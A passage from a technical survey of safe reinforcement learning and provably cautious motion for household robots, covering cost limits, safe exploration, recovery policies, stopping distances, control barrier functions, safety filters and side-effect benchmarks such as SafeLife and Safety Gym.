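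A newer proof by Mestres and colleagues covers all of training. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a fixed margin. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks toward that margin. A designer can stay within the original limit by subtracting the margin from the limit used in training. Part of the margin comes from sampling error and shrinks with more runs, while the rest comes from bias in the learning algorithm's estimates.

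The problem is the number of runs required. For a policy with 10,000 adjustable parameters, an allowed sampling error of 0.1, and a 95% chance that the bound holds through 1,000 updates, the formula requires about 41 million runs per update if no component of a gradient sample exceeds 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet this requirement and that they have no tight figures for the bias. Their robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees, a result that doesn't depend on the proof and isn't explained by it.

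### Averages and rare disasters

Even a perfectly enforced limit on expected cost permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per run, a scratched table has a cost of 1 and a kitchen fire has a cost of 1,000. A robot that scratches the table in one run out of ten meets the limit. So does a robot that never scratches anything but starts a fire once in 10,000 runs. If 1,000 households each used the second robot ten times a day, there would be about one fire a day. Testing could easily miss this, because 1,000 test runs would have about a 90% chance of including no fire, and the measured cost would then be zero.

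Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of limit. These three show the main differences:

| Limit on | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average total cost ≤ d | rare disasters |
| Probability of any violation | P(at least one unsafe step in a run) ≤ p | any amount of damage in a share p of runs |
| Every step | P(cost of this step ≤ limit) = 1, for all steps | small harms that add up |

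The average number of unsafe steps per run and the share of runs with any unsafe step can rank robots differently. Suppose one robot holds its gripper over a hot stove for 50 steps in 1% of runs, and another does so for one step in 40% of runs. The first averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run and the second 0.4, so a limit of 0.45 on the average rejects the first robot and accepts the second, although the first is unsafe in far fewer runs.

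The probability of any violation is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a violation can limit the expected number to 0.01. This limit is stricter than necessary and would reject the first robot, which already meets the 1% target. Mestres and colleagues used this kind of conversion in their experiments. When they limited the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because one safe-or-unsafe result for a whole run gives the robot little information.

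The strictest type of cost limit applies to every step. According to Wachi and colleagues, it usually lowers the reward, but most methods that guarantee safety during training use it. It also requires certainty, which is rarely possible with physical machines. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that there is typically a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system.

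### Exploring only where there is a way back

Most theories of how a robot should explore while it learns assume that it can eventually reach any state from any other, so it can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced this assumption with the requirement that a robot recalled at a random moment must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability.

Their algorithm keeps beliefs about the parts of the world that the robot hasn't seen. After each step, it updates these beliefs, finds the best policy for returning home from every state, and then finds the most informative exploration policy that keeps the probability of return high enough. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. The researchers therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Every policy that meets this condition is safe under the robot's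 beliefs, but the condition also rules out some safe policies.

One test of the method used a grid where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. In one case, moving east would leave the robot unable to return if an unseen square had one particular height out of the five possible, so the probability of return was 0.8. The robot did not make the move when the required probability of return was 1, but did when the requirement was low enough. On simulated Martian terrain, a rover with a required probability of 0.98 learned more than twice as much about the landscape as one with no safety requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater.

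Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that a list of forbidden states and actions isn't enough to ensure safety. In one of their examples, the same action belongs to both a safe plan and an unsafe one, because safety depends on how often the robot takes it. Setting out can also be unsafe even when a way back exists, because the robot may know that one of two paths leads home but not which one.

For a household robot, the main weakness is the definition of "home". If home means only the charging dock, the robot can smash every glass in the kitchen and still return, but if it also means that everything in the kitchen is unchanged, the robot can't use eggs to make an omelette.

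### Growing a safe set from a known starting point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system without ever trying an unsafe one. The algorithm needs at least one setting already known to be safe, and a limit L on how quickly the result can change between neighboring settings.

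Suppose a robot arm carries a glass of water, and a setting from 0 to 10 controls how it brakes. The score is the smallest distance between the water and the rim, which should be as large as possible and must never be less than 5 mm. The designer knows that setting 4 is safe and assumes that the score changes by at most 2 mm per unit of the setting.

1. The arm tries setting 4. Allowing for measurement error, the score is at least 11 mm.
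2. The score can fall by another 6 mm before it reaches the limit, so every setting within 6/2 = 3 units is safe. The safe set is now 1 to 7.
3. Within this set, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings that might expand the set. It tries whichever of these has the most uncertain score.
4. Suppose it tries setting 7 and finds a score of at least 9 mm. Everything within 4/2 = 2 units is then safe, and the set grows to 9.
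5. The algorithm repeats this until no trial could expand the set or improve much on the best setting found.

The safety check is pessimistic because it uses the lowest plausible score and the steepest allowed drop. Sui and colleagues proved that with high probability every setting the algorithm tries is safe, and that after a finite number of trials it finds nearly the best setting it can safely reach. The algorithm may miss a better setting that it could reach only by trying unsafe ones.

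The proof depends on L. If the score could change by 4 mm per unit, setting 7 might score 11 − 12 = −1 mm and spill the water, even though the algorithm had declared it safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticizes existing methods for adding a critical parameter like L, and notes that most of them work only on a finite list of settings. Sui and colleagues said that in practice SafeOpt can do without L and rely on its statistical estimates of the score, but those estimates also assume that similar settings give similar results.

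In SafeOpt, one trial doesn't affect the next. But a moving robot has to get from one state to another, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the growing safe set with returnability. The robot may enter a new state only if its estimates show that the state is safe, if it can get there from a safe state, and if it can return through safe states.

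### Recovery policies

Another approach lets the robot learn freely inside a safe region and hands control to a separate recovery policy whenever the robot leaves that region. The handover can interfere with learning. Many algorithms make an action more likely if the run went better than expected and less likely if it went worse, assuming that the main policy, the one being trained, chose the action. Suppose a robot reaches across a table too fast, the recovery policy brakes and pulls the arm back, and the run ends well. An ordinary update then credits the main policy with braking, though the recovery policy chose to brake.

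The standard correction compares how likely each policy was to choose the action. It fails when the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, because the ratio of probability densities is then undefined. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the learner can simply leave these actions out:

gradient = expected value of [ Σ 1(sₜ is in the safe region) · ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] · (total reward)

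The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the main policy. 1(·) equals 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside, and ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the adjustment that makes the action aₜ more likely. Adjusting the main policy doesn't change the recovery policy, so the recovery actions contribute nothing to the gradient. The total reward still includes the rewards received during the recovery.

This theorem is about whether learning moves in the right direction, and it doesn't limit the number of falls. The full algorithm also copies the recovery policy's actions from successful recoveries. This selective copying is deliberately biased, and it was essential on the simulated robot with the least reliable recovery policy. There, the full algorithm reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while variants without the check for success reached it in at most two.

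On three simulated robots, SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with ordinary training. These figures exclude falls that happened while training the recovery policy. Including them lowers the factors to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8. A bad recovery policy can be worse than none. On a fourth simulated robot, one led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training.

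The robot may also come to depend on the recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues bounded the difference between the robot's performance with and without that policy, but with γ = 0.99 their bound is informative only if the robot would spend less than 1% of its time outside the safe region using the main policy alone. They recommend keeping the recovery policy after training.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that decides before each action whether to switch to a cautious policy. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. With a budget of 1, a cost so far of 0.4 and a forecast of 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the robot may take the action. If the cost so far is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.6, the total is 1.1 and the cautious policy takes over. The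 researchers proved that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the budget in every round of learning.

### What a cluttered kitchen breaks

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the world behaves. The proofs above mostly assume a measurable cost, a safe starting point, and dynamics that are smooth or well modeled.

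A cost limit covers only the damage that the robot can detect. Balaji and colleagues could read each object's health from their simulator, but a robot has no such reading for a hairline crack in a real mug. If a robot knocks over a vase without detecting it, the recorded cost is zero and the robot stays within its limit. Harm that occurs after the run ends also goes unrecorded.

The safe starting policy is easy to provide for a robot standing at its dock, which can stay there, but harder for one holding a pot of soup. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy whose expected future cost, from any state, is no higher than that of the best policy. An emergency stop may not meet this condition, so the robot would need a safe way to put down whatever it might be carrying.

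Contact violates the smoothness assumption. A glass near the edge of a counter may stand safely in one position but fall if the robot places it a millimeter farther out. Suppose the score drops from 10 to 0 over that millimeter and the safety threshold is 5. SafeOpt then needs an L of 10 per millimeter, so a trial that scores 10 certifies only positions within half a millimeter, and the safe set would hardly grow.

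Learning a model of the kitchen doesn't remove the difficulty. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm draws many possible models of the world and requires the policy to stay within the budget in all of them. The proof works if at least one model is close to the truth, but the number of models required grows very quickly with the number of variables that describe the world. With moderate values for the other terms in their formula, 10 variables require about 10 million models and 20 variables require about 32 trillion. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers. They also assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, and a child running through the room doesn't fit that assumption well.

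The proofs generally assume that the rules of the environment stay the same, and many also assume that each run starts afresh. In a kitchen, people buy new glasses, move the toaster or leave a knife on the counter, and whatever the robot broke yesterday is still broken. The assumptions are more realistic for the robot's own body, whose speed, tilt and joint forces it can measure at every step. Accordingly, the experiments tracked the body. Mestres and colleagues limited a humanoid's height and tilt, and Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls.

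## What can be proved about cautious motion

Proofs about cautious motion concern how closely and how fast a robot may approach objects and people. The simplest precaution is a safety margin, where the planner (the program that chooses the robot's path) treats every object as a few centimeters larger than it is. A fixed margin is not enough on its own, because a faster robot needs more room to stop.

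### Stopping in time

A robot that moves at speed v, takes a time τ (tau) to react and then brakes at rate b needs

stopping distance = v·τ + v²/(2b)

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake and 0.25 m while braking, or 0.35 m in total. At 2 m/s it takes 1.2 m to stop, more than three times as far.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved that a wheeled robot that keeps this kind of distance never hits a stationary obstacle. Their formula also allows for a robot that speeds up during its reaction time, which raises the distance in the example to 0.41 m if the acceleration is 1 m/s². They used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. The result holds for any speed, reaction time and braking rate, and for both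 curved and straight paths.

The robot starts at rest. It may begin a new movement only if it could continue that movement until its next decision and then brake to a halt without hitting anything. If no new movement passes this check, the robot brakes along its current path, which passed the check earlier. It therefore always has a verified plan for stopping. *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025) applies a similar rule to robot arms, limiting the arm's speed so that it can always stop without causing a collision.

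People keep moving while the robot brakes. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.6 m/s as the walking speed that safety engineers use to calculate separation distances. Someone walking toward the robot at that speed covers 0.96 m in the 0.6 s it takes to stop. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot passively safe if it is always at a standstill when a collision happens. Such a robot could still stop so close in front of someone that the person runs into it. A stricter condition, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave people enough room to react and stop. The table assumes that a person takes 0.5 s to react and then slows down at 2 m/s².

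| Guarantee | Distance added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No collision with stationary objects | none | 0.35 m |
| No collision while the robot is moving | 0.96 m for the person's approach | 1.31 m |
| The person can also stop in time | 1.44 m for the person's reaction and braking | 2.75 m |

### Limiting the probability of a collision

These distances assume that the robot knows where everything is. In practice, it can only estimate its own position and those of objects. A chance constraint accounts for this uncertainty by capping the probability of a collision. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) calls a robot's configuration ε-safe if that probability is at most 1 − ε, so an ε of 0.99 allows a 1% chance of collision.

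The cap on the chance of contact determines how wide the margin must be. Suppose a gripper passes a glass, and the error in the estimated gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A margin of 2.3 cm then limits the chance of contact to about 1%.

If a movement has 100 steps with a 1% chance of collision at each, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 63%. A planner can limit the chance for the whole movement to 1% by allowing only 0.01% per step, which increases the required safety margin to 3.7 cm. This margin is wider than necessary if the errors hardly change from step to step, as when a camera is slightly misaligned.

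The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed distribution. A bell curve describes small errors in locating a glass, but not the possibility that the camera misses the glass entirely. A single cap also applies equally to brushing against a sofa and knocking over a pan of boiling water, so a household robot would need different caps for different objects.

### States from which no action helps

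A robot that is not touching anything may already be in an inevitable collision state, which means it will collide whatever it does. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s toward a cabinet 0.2 m away, and needing 0.25 m to brake, will hit the cabinet unless it can steer away. A planner that checks only for current contact would detect the problem too late.

Reachability analysis finds all such states by working backward from the collision. In a small example, a robot drives toward a wall along a line of cells and cannot turn. Its speed, measured in cells per step, is at most 3. At each step, it can change its speed by up to 1, and then it moves at the new speed. It crashes if the gap to the wall falls to zero.

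1. The first pass finds the states from which every choice causes a crash in the next step. At speed 2, the robot must move at least one cell, so a gap of 1 is lost. At speed 3, it must move at least two cells, so gaps of 1 and 2 are lost.
2. The second pass finds the states from which every choice leads to a crash or to a state already lost. At speed 3 with a gap of 3, the hardest braking leaves the robot at speed 2 with a gap of 1, so this state is lost too.
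3. The third pass finds nothing new. The robot can avoid the wall from all remaining states with a positive gap.

For continuous motion, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a value for every state, which is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from then on. If the value is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the calculation can assume the worst possible disturbances and obstacles that move as if they were trying to hit the robot. Under these assumptions, the robot may already be in danger while it is still far from an obstacle.

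The amount of computation grows steeply with the number of variables. A table with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 entries if the only variables are the gap and the speed. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so its table would need 10²⁸ entries, even without the objects in the kitchen. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) replaced the table with a neural network for a humanoid with 29 joints. This makes the calculation practical, but the guarantee no longer holds because the network only estimates the values.

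### A speed limit that tightens near obstacles

A control barrier function avoids computing the whole table. Let h be the gap between the robot and an obstacle, minus the required margin. If the gap is 0.5 m and the margin is 0.1 m, h is 0.4 m. The robot is safe as long as h doesn't fall below zero. To ensure this, the method limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number chosen by the designer. If the obstacle is stationary and the robot approaches it at speed v, h shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes

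v ≤ α · h

With α = 2 per second and h = 0.4 m, the robot may approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. When h has fallen to 0.1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s.

A short calculation shows why the robot never crosses the boundary. The rate of change of h · e^(αt), where t is the time since the start, is (dh/dt + αh) · e^(αt). The condition keeps the bracket at zero or above, so h · e^(αt) never falls below its starting value h₀. Therefore

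h ≥ h₀ · e^(−αt)

The right side keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If the robot in the example always moves at the highest allowed speed, h is still about 0.05 m after one second.

The same condition covers moving obstacles and robots that are already too close. If a person approaches at 0.5 m/s, h shrinks at that rate even when the robot stands still, so the robot's limit drops from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s. If the person approaches at 1 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s. It must also back away at that speed if it's 0.1 m inside the margin of a stationary object.

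The derivation assumes that the robot can change its speed as required. A robot moving at the limit must slow down at a rate of αv, which is 1.6 m/s² at 0.8 m/s. Brakes capable of b = 2 m/s² are enough for that, but at h = 1 m the condition allows a speed of 2 m/s, which requires braking at 4 m/s². The designer has to cap the speed at b/α, or 1 m/s in this example, or choose a function h that takes braking into account. Otherwise, the robot could satisfy the condition until it reaches a state where no available action satisfies it.

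### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter applies this condition to whatever action the robot's policy proposes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, and Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built filters of this kind for VLA models. In its basic form, the filter solves a small optimization problem at each moment:

choose u to minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

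Here u is the action the robot will carry out, and the filter minimizes the squared difference between u and the proposed action. Suppose the policy proposes moving toward a glass at 1.0 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s, and the limit on the approach speed is 0.8 m/s. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.8 m/s and keeps the sideways speed unchanged, for a squared difference of 0.2² = 0.04. Stopping would also be safe, but the squared difference would be 1.0² + 0.3² = 1.09. If the policy had proposed approaching at 0.5 m/s, the filter would have changed nothing.

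A real room contains many awkwardly shaped objects, and no part of the arm may hit them. Wilkinson and colleagues compute a single h for the whole workspace from a three-dimensional map of occupied space. They set h to zero on the surface of every obstacle and solve Poisson's equation in the space between obstacles. The result is like a sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. The filter checks the condition at hundreds of points on the arm and on any object it holds. The researchers enlarge the obstacles on the map to cover the gaps between these points.

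This takes much less computation than full reachability analysis because the map has only three dimensions, however many joints the arm has. Finer maps still take much longer to process. For a space 2.4 m across, processing took 6.5 ms with 3 cm cells but about 2 s with 0.5 cm cells. A coarse map combined with a 1 cm map of the area around the task took 8.5 ms.

### A robot too cautious to move

Worst-case reasoning can bring a robot to a halt in a busy room, which roboticists call the freezing problem. Based on the distances in the table above, a robot that must leave everyone room to react and stop can't move even at a crawl while anyone is within 1.6 m. In a small kitchen, that could mean standing still until everybody leaves.

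A weaker guarantee, that the robot will be stationary when any collision happens, is considerably less restrictive. It allows speeds of up to 0.77 m/s when the nearest person is 1 m away and 0.15 m/s at 0.3 m. This seems a reasonable compromise for a light robot with empty hands, but not for one carrying a knife.

Another approach is to assume that obstacles behave less hostilely. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot can cross a moving obstacle's path without a collision if the obstacle never slows below some minimum speed. They needed this assumption because an obstacle that stops in the crossing can block the robot forever. People in kitchens often stop in the way, so the proof is of limited use there. A planner could instead predict what people will probably do and use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a collision, but its safety would then depend on the predictions.

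The researchers also proved that a robot with a clear path always reaches its destination by a deadline if the deadline is late enough and the destination is large enough to stop in. At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, with the reaction time and braking used above, the destination must be more than 11 cm long. This at least shows that the stopping rule itself doesn't prevent useful work.

A filter can freeze a robot even when no people are around. If a glass stands directly between the gripper and its target, and the policy keeps directing the arm straight ahead, the filter slows the arm until it barely moves but doesn't plan a path around the glass. Wilkinson and colleagues observed failures in which the policy's next step was unsafe and the arm needed a longer plan. They suggest combining the filter with a method that plans further ahead.

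### Errors in perception

A proof about motion doesn't cover obstacles that the robot hasn't detected. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if, as they explicitly assume, the software has identified it correctly and the computed ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. However, the software selects only the most critical obstacle, and to remove noise, it discards the 20% of measured points farthest from that obstacle's center. If some of those points belong to the handle of a mug, the ellipsoid may leave the handle out, and the gripper could hit it without contradicting the theorem.

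Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole arm and all mapped obstacles, but it requires the map to include everything that is there. Fast obstacles are a problem because the map lags behind them. The researchers update h 40 times per second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 4 cm between updates. The guarantee for a held object fails if the object slips too far in the gripper.

The usual reply is to include the errors in the proof. Mitsch and colleagues showed that if a position estimate is never wrong by more than a known amount, adding that amount to the required distance restores the guarantee. The same approach works for weak brakes. If they deliver only half the expected force, the braking distance in the example grows from 0.25 m to 0.5 m. The researchers require a robot with a limited view to be able to stop within the part of its path it can see, so it would have to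 slow down before a blind corner. They also describe how to turn the proofs into monitors that check during operation whether the robot still behaves like the model.

These replies are convincing for errors with a known limit, such as the inaccuracy of a distance sensor, but missing a glass is not such an error. The proof is still useful for identifying which errors engineers must measure, but they have to measure them through tests.

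### Tasks that need contact

A robot has to touch a cup to wash it, so Wilkinson and colleagues remove the object to be picked up, and the place where it should go, from the map of obstacles. The arm can then reach both, but the filter no longer protects them. For example, it would not stop the gripper from crushing an egg that it was supposed to pick up.

A "no contact" rule is also too weak when one object can pull on another. In Tsai and colleagues' example, a lamp's cord drags a pitcher off the table although the arm never comes near the pitcher. A filter that treats the lamp as part of the arm might still miss this if it models the lamp as a rigid object without a cord.

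The unsafe set can also include states other than collisions, such as those in which the robot presses too hard on an object. An engineer can define h as the force an object tolerates minus the force currently on it. Suppose an egg tolerates 5 N, the gripper presses with 3 N, and each millimeter of further closing adds 1 N. With α = 2 per second, the force may rise by at most 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 N per second, so the gripper may close at no more than 4 mm/s. This limit falls to zero as the force approaches 5 N.

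This works only if the engineer knows how much force the object tolerates and how stiff it is. If each millimeter actually adds 10 N, closing at 4 mm/s raises the force by 40 N per second, ten times the permitted rate. A control barrier function can also keep a cup of water out of the space above a laptop if the robot has a correct boundary for that space.

### When standing still is dangerous

Proofs of passive safety treat a robot at rest as safe, but a robot that stops while holding a hot pan can still burn someone who walks into it. Its planner should find a heatproof place for the pan before the robot picks it up, because there may be no free surface within reach later.

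Carrying liquid changes a robot's stopping distance. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) ran the water experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite. They modeled the liquid as a pendulum and had the controller recalculate the fastest spill-free stop 20 times per second, with a permitted tilt of 5 degrees. With water 60 mm deep, the gentle stop took 0.27 s longer than an ordinary one at one point of the arm's motion. At another point it took 0.68 s, against 0.70 s for the ordinary stop, and still reduced the tilt from 8.9 to 5.7 degrees. The extra time depends on how the arm is moving when the stop begins.

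A planner that ignores the load would underestimate its stopping distance. If soup limits a robot's braking to 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², its stopping distance at 1 m/s rises from 0.35 m to 0.6 m. Errors in the liquid model also matter. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made its pendulum 50% too long, the tilt reached 7.7 degrees. Their method also assumes that the arm can move in any direction while stopping, which may not be true in a cluttered kitchen.

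Legged robots present a more basic problem, because cutting the power, the traditional emergency stop on an industrial machine, makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding and colleagues point out that its safe state is a balanced standstill, which it can hold only while its sensors, computer and motors work. Stopping too abruptly can also topple it, and a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step first. In their setup, the worst-case time from detecting a person to standing still was about 1.1 s, long enough for somebody walking at 1.6 m/s to cover almost 1.8 m.

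The researchers cut the communication link to a Unitree G1 humanoid in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare, and the researchers don't claim that the robot's balance control meets certification requirements.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely under a fixed fallback controller. Long and colleagues use two such networks. One estimates the probability that the robot will come to a standstill before it falls, and the other estimates how close its body is to a state from which it can't recover. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates are favorable over several consecutive readings. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists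 motion, and drops to the ground.

In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined at higher speeds. The predictions wrongly approved 3.89% of the states from which the robot would have fallen, and 99.78% of all approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same starting states, the robot would also have rejected roughly a third of the stops that would have succeeded. Each of these rejections would cause an unnecessary fall, which could do more damage in a living room than stopping.

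## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Most early experiments on side effects used gridworlds, in which a simulated robot, usually called an agent, moves between squares on a small board. Researchers can work out the best behavior by hand and compare it with the agent's.

### Gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three measures of deviation in their sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where a box blocks the agent's way. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. If it takes a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the side and can still move it afterward. Each agent practiced for 9,000 runs with less and less random exploration, then for 1,000 runs with none. A score of 1 means ideal behavior and 0 means the unwanted behavior.

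| World | Score without a penalty | Penalties that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | five of eight variants with the inaction baseline |
| Box | 0 | unreachability with any baseline |

The first two worlds test whether a penalty creates a new problem, and agents without a penalty did well in them. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents harm. The relative reachability and attainable utility penalties did well in all three worlds when combined with the stepwise inaction baseline.

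The researchers chose λ, the weight of the penalty, by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each world and keeping the one with the best score. This score reflected the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. Nobody has such a score for a kitchen, because it would have to cover every kind of damage in advance. The experiments therefore show that a good λ exists in these worlds, but not that a designer could find it without such a score.

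*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* avoids this problem by using the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task, which can be found without knowing what counts as damage. In the paper's vase world, the vase stands on the shortest path. The paper also adds worlds where the agent collects two or three coins, with an equal number of boxes in the way. The coins disappear when the agent takes them, so every agent has to do something irreversible. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run.

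| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

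The bonus for being able to return fails in the box and coin worlds because the agent loses it whatever it does. The future-task bonus with a baseline works perfectly when the computer can calculate it exactly, which is good evidence for the mechanism in a world with few objects and a fully visible state. But three boxes and three coins were already too many for the exact calculation. The neural network that replaced it prevented about two thirds of the side effects in that world. The network was tiny, so a larger one might do better.

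### SafeLife

SafeLife, a test suite by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, is far larger than these gridworlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, by Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), describes the rules, under which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes alive and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way.

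In SafeLife, the agent earns rewards for building gray cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells play the role of the vase and don't affect the reward. SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal on four tasks.

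| Task | Side effects compared with an unpenalized agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Removing | 75% | about the same |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, the penalty could raise the reward, and the researchers suspect this is because it also guided the agent's learning. They compared it with a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The simpler penalty prevented more side effects on the removal task and among the extra green cells, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

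These agents were trained and tested on the same eight levels, which makes the results look better than they would in a new home. In a second series of runs, the researchers also tried the easy building task with a new level every time. The standard version of the penalty left 78% of the side effects and reduced the agent's reward by about a fifth. With a more detailed encoding of what the agent saw, about as many side effects remained, but the agent kept almost all of its reward. Even on eight fixed levels, the standard version left 52% of the side effects in this second series, compared with 28% in the first.

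Raising λ reduced side effects mainly by stopping the agent from working:

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding auxiliary goals didn't help either. With eight goals instead of one, the reward fell from 30.9 to 0.2, although extra goals had been harmless in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues had no explanation for this.

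Miret and colleagues wanted side-effect avoidance to transfer from one task to another. They trained a separate "safe agent" only to avoid side effects, then trained the working agent to stay close to the safe agent's choices. They could reuse the safe agent on new tasks without further training. On 100 unseen levels, the method matched agents trained with a side-effect penalty for their particular task. This supports the idea of a general remedy, but the safe agent learned from SafeLife's own measure of side effects, which someone had to define beforehand.

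### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), built to compare algorithms that learn under a cost limit, moved the experiments from grid squares to continuous motion. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe 18 environments whose layout changes at random before every run, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. They recommend three measures: the final policy's reward, whether that policy stays within the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training. The third is needed because the first two don't count damage the agent does while learning.

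The researchers tested two standard unconstrained learning algorithms, versions of both with an adjustable Lagrangian multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). They included the unconstrained algorithms to show that doing well at the tasks doesn't automatically make an agent safe. To their surprise, CPO, which Joshua Achiam had helped to invent, did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

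CPO had looked much better two years earlier, when Achiam and colleagues found that it approximately respected the limit in all their environments and matched it almost exactly in the two simplest. As expected, the Lagrangian-style method they compared it with sometimes exceeded the limit during training. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) supports the less favorable result. In its tests, CPO broke the limit in all four tasks, including a circle task from the 2017 work, and the paper attributes this to approximation errors. CPO also earned the highest reward in two of the tasks, but this means little because it exceeded the limit.

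*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a maintained and extended version of these environments. *SB-TRPO* (2025) used it to test ten existing algorithms with a cost budget of zero, and reported the probability of safe behavior alongside the reward. For a household robot, that probability is more useful than an average cost, which could hide rare disasters.

All these tests measure whether an agent respects a cost that someone has written down. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that a cost function can be wrong or incomplete just as a reward can, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. They reply that an algorithm can learn costs from people, and they expect learned costs to transfer well, because a rule against hitting people applies to any job, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another. This is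 plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

### A household arm that leaves things in place

*Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) tested a penalty in simulated homes. A wheeled robot with an arm had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place within 200 steps. It received depth images and the position of its goal, but not the full state of the room. In one example, the robot delivered a pot to the dining table but pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter on the way.

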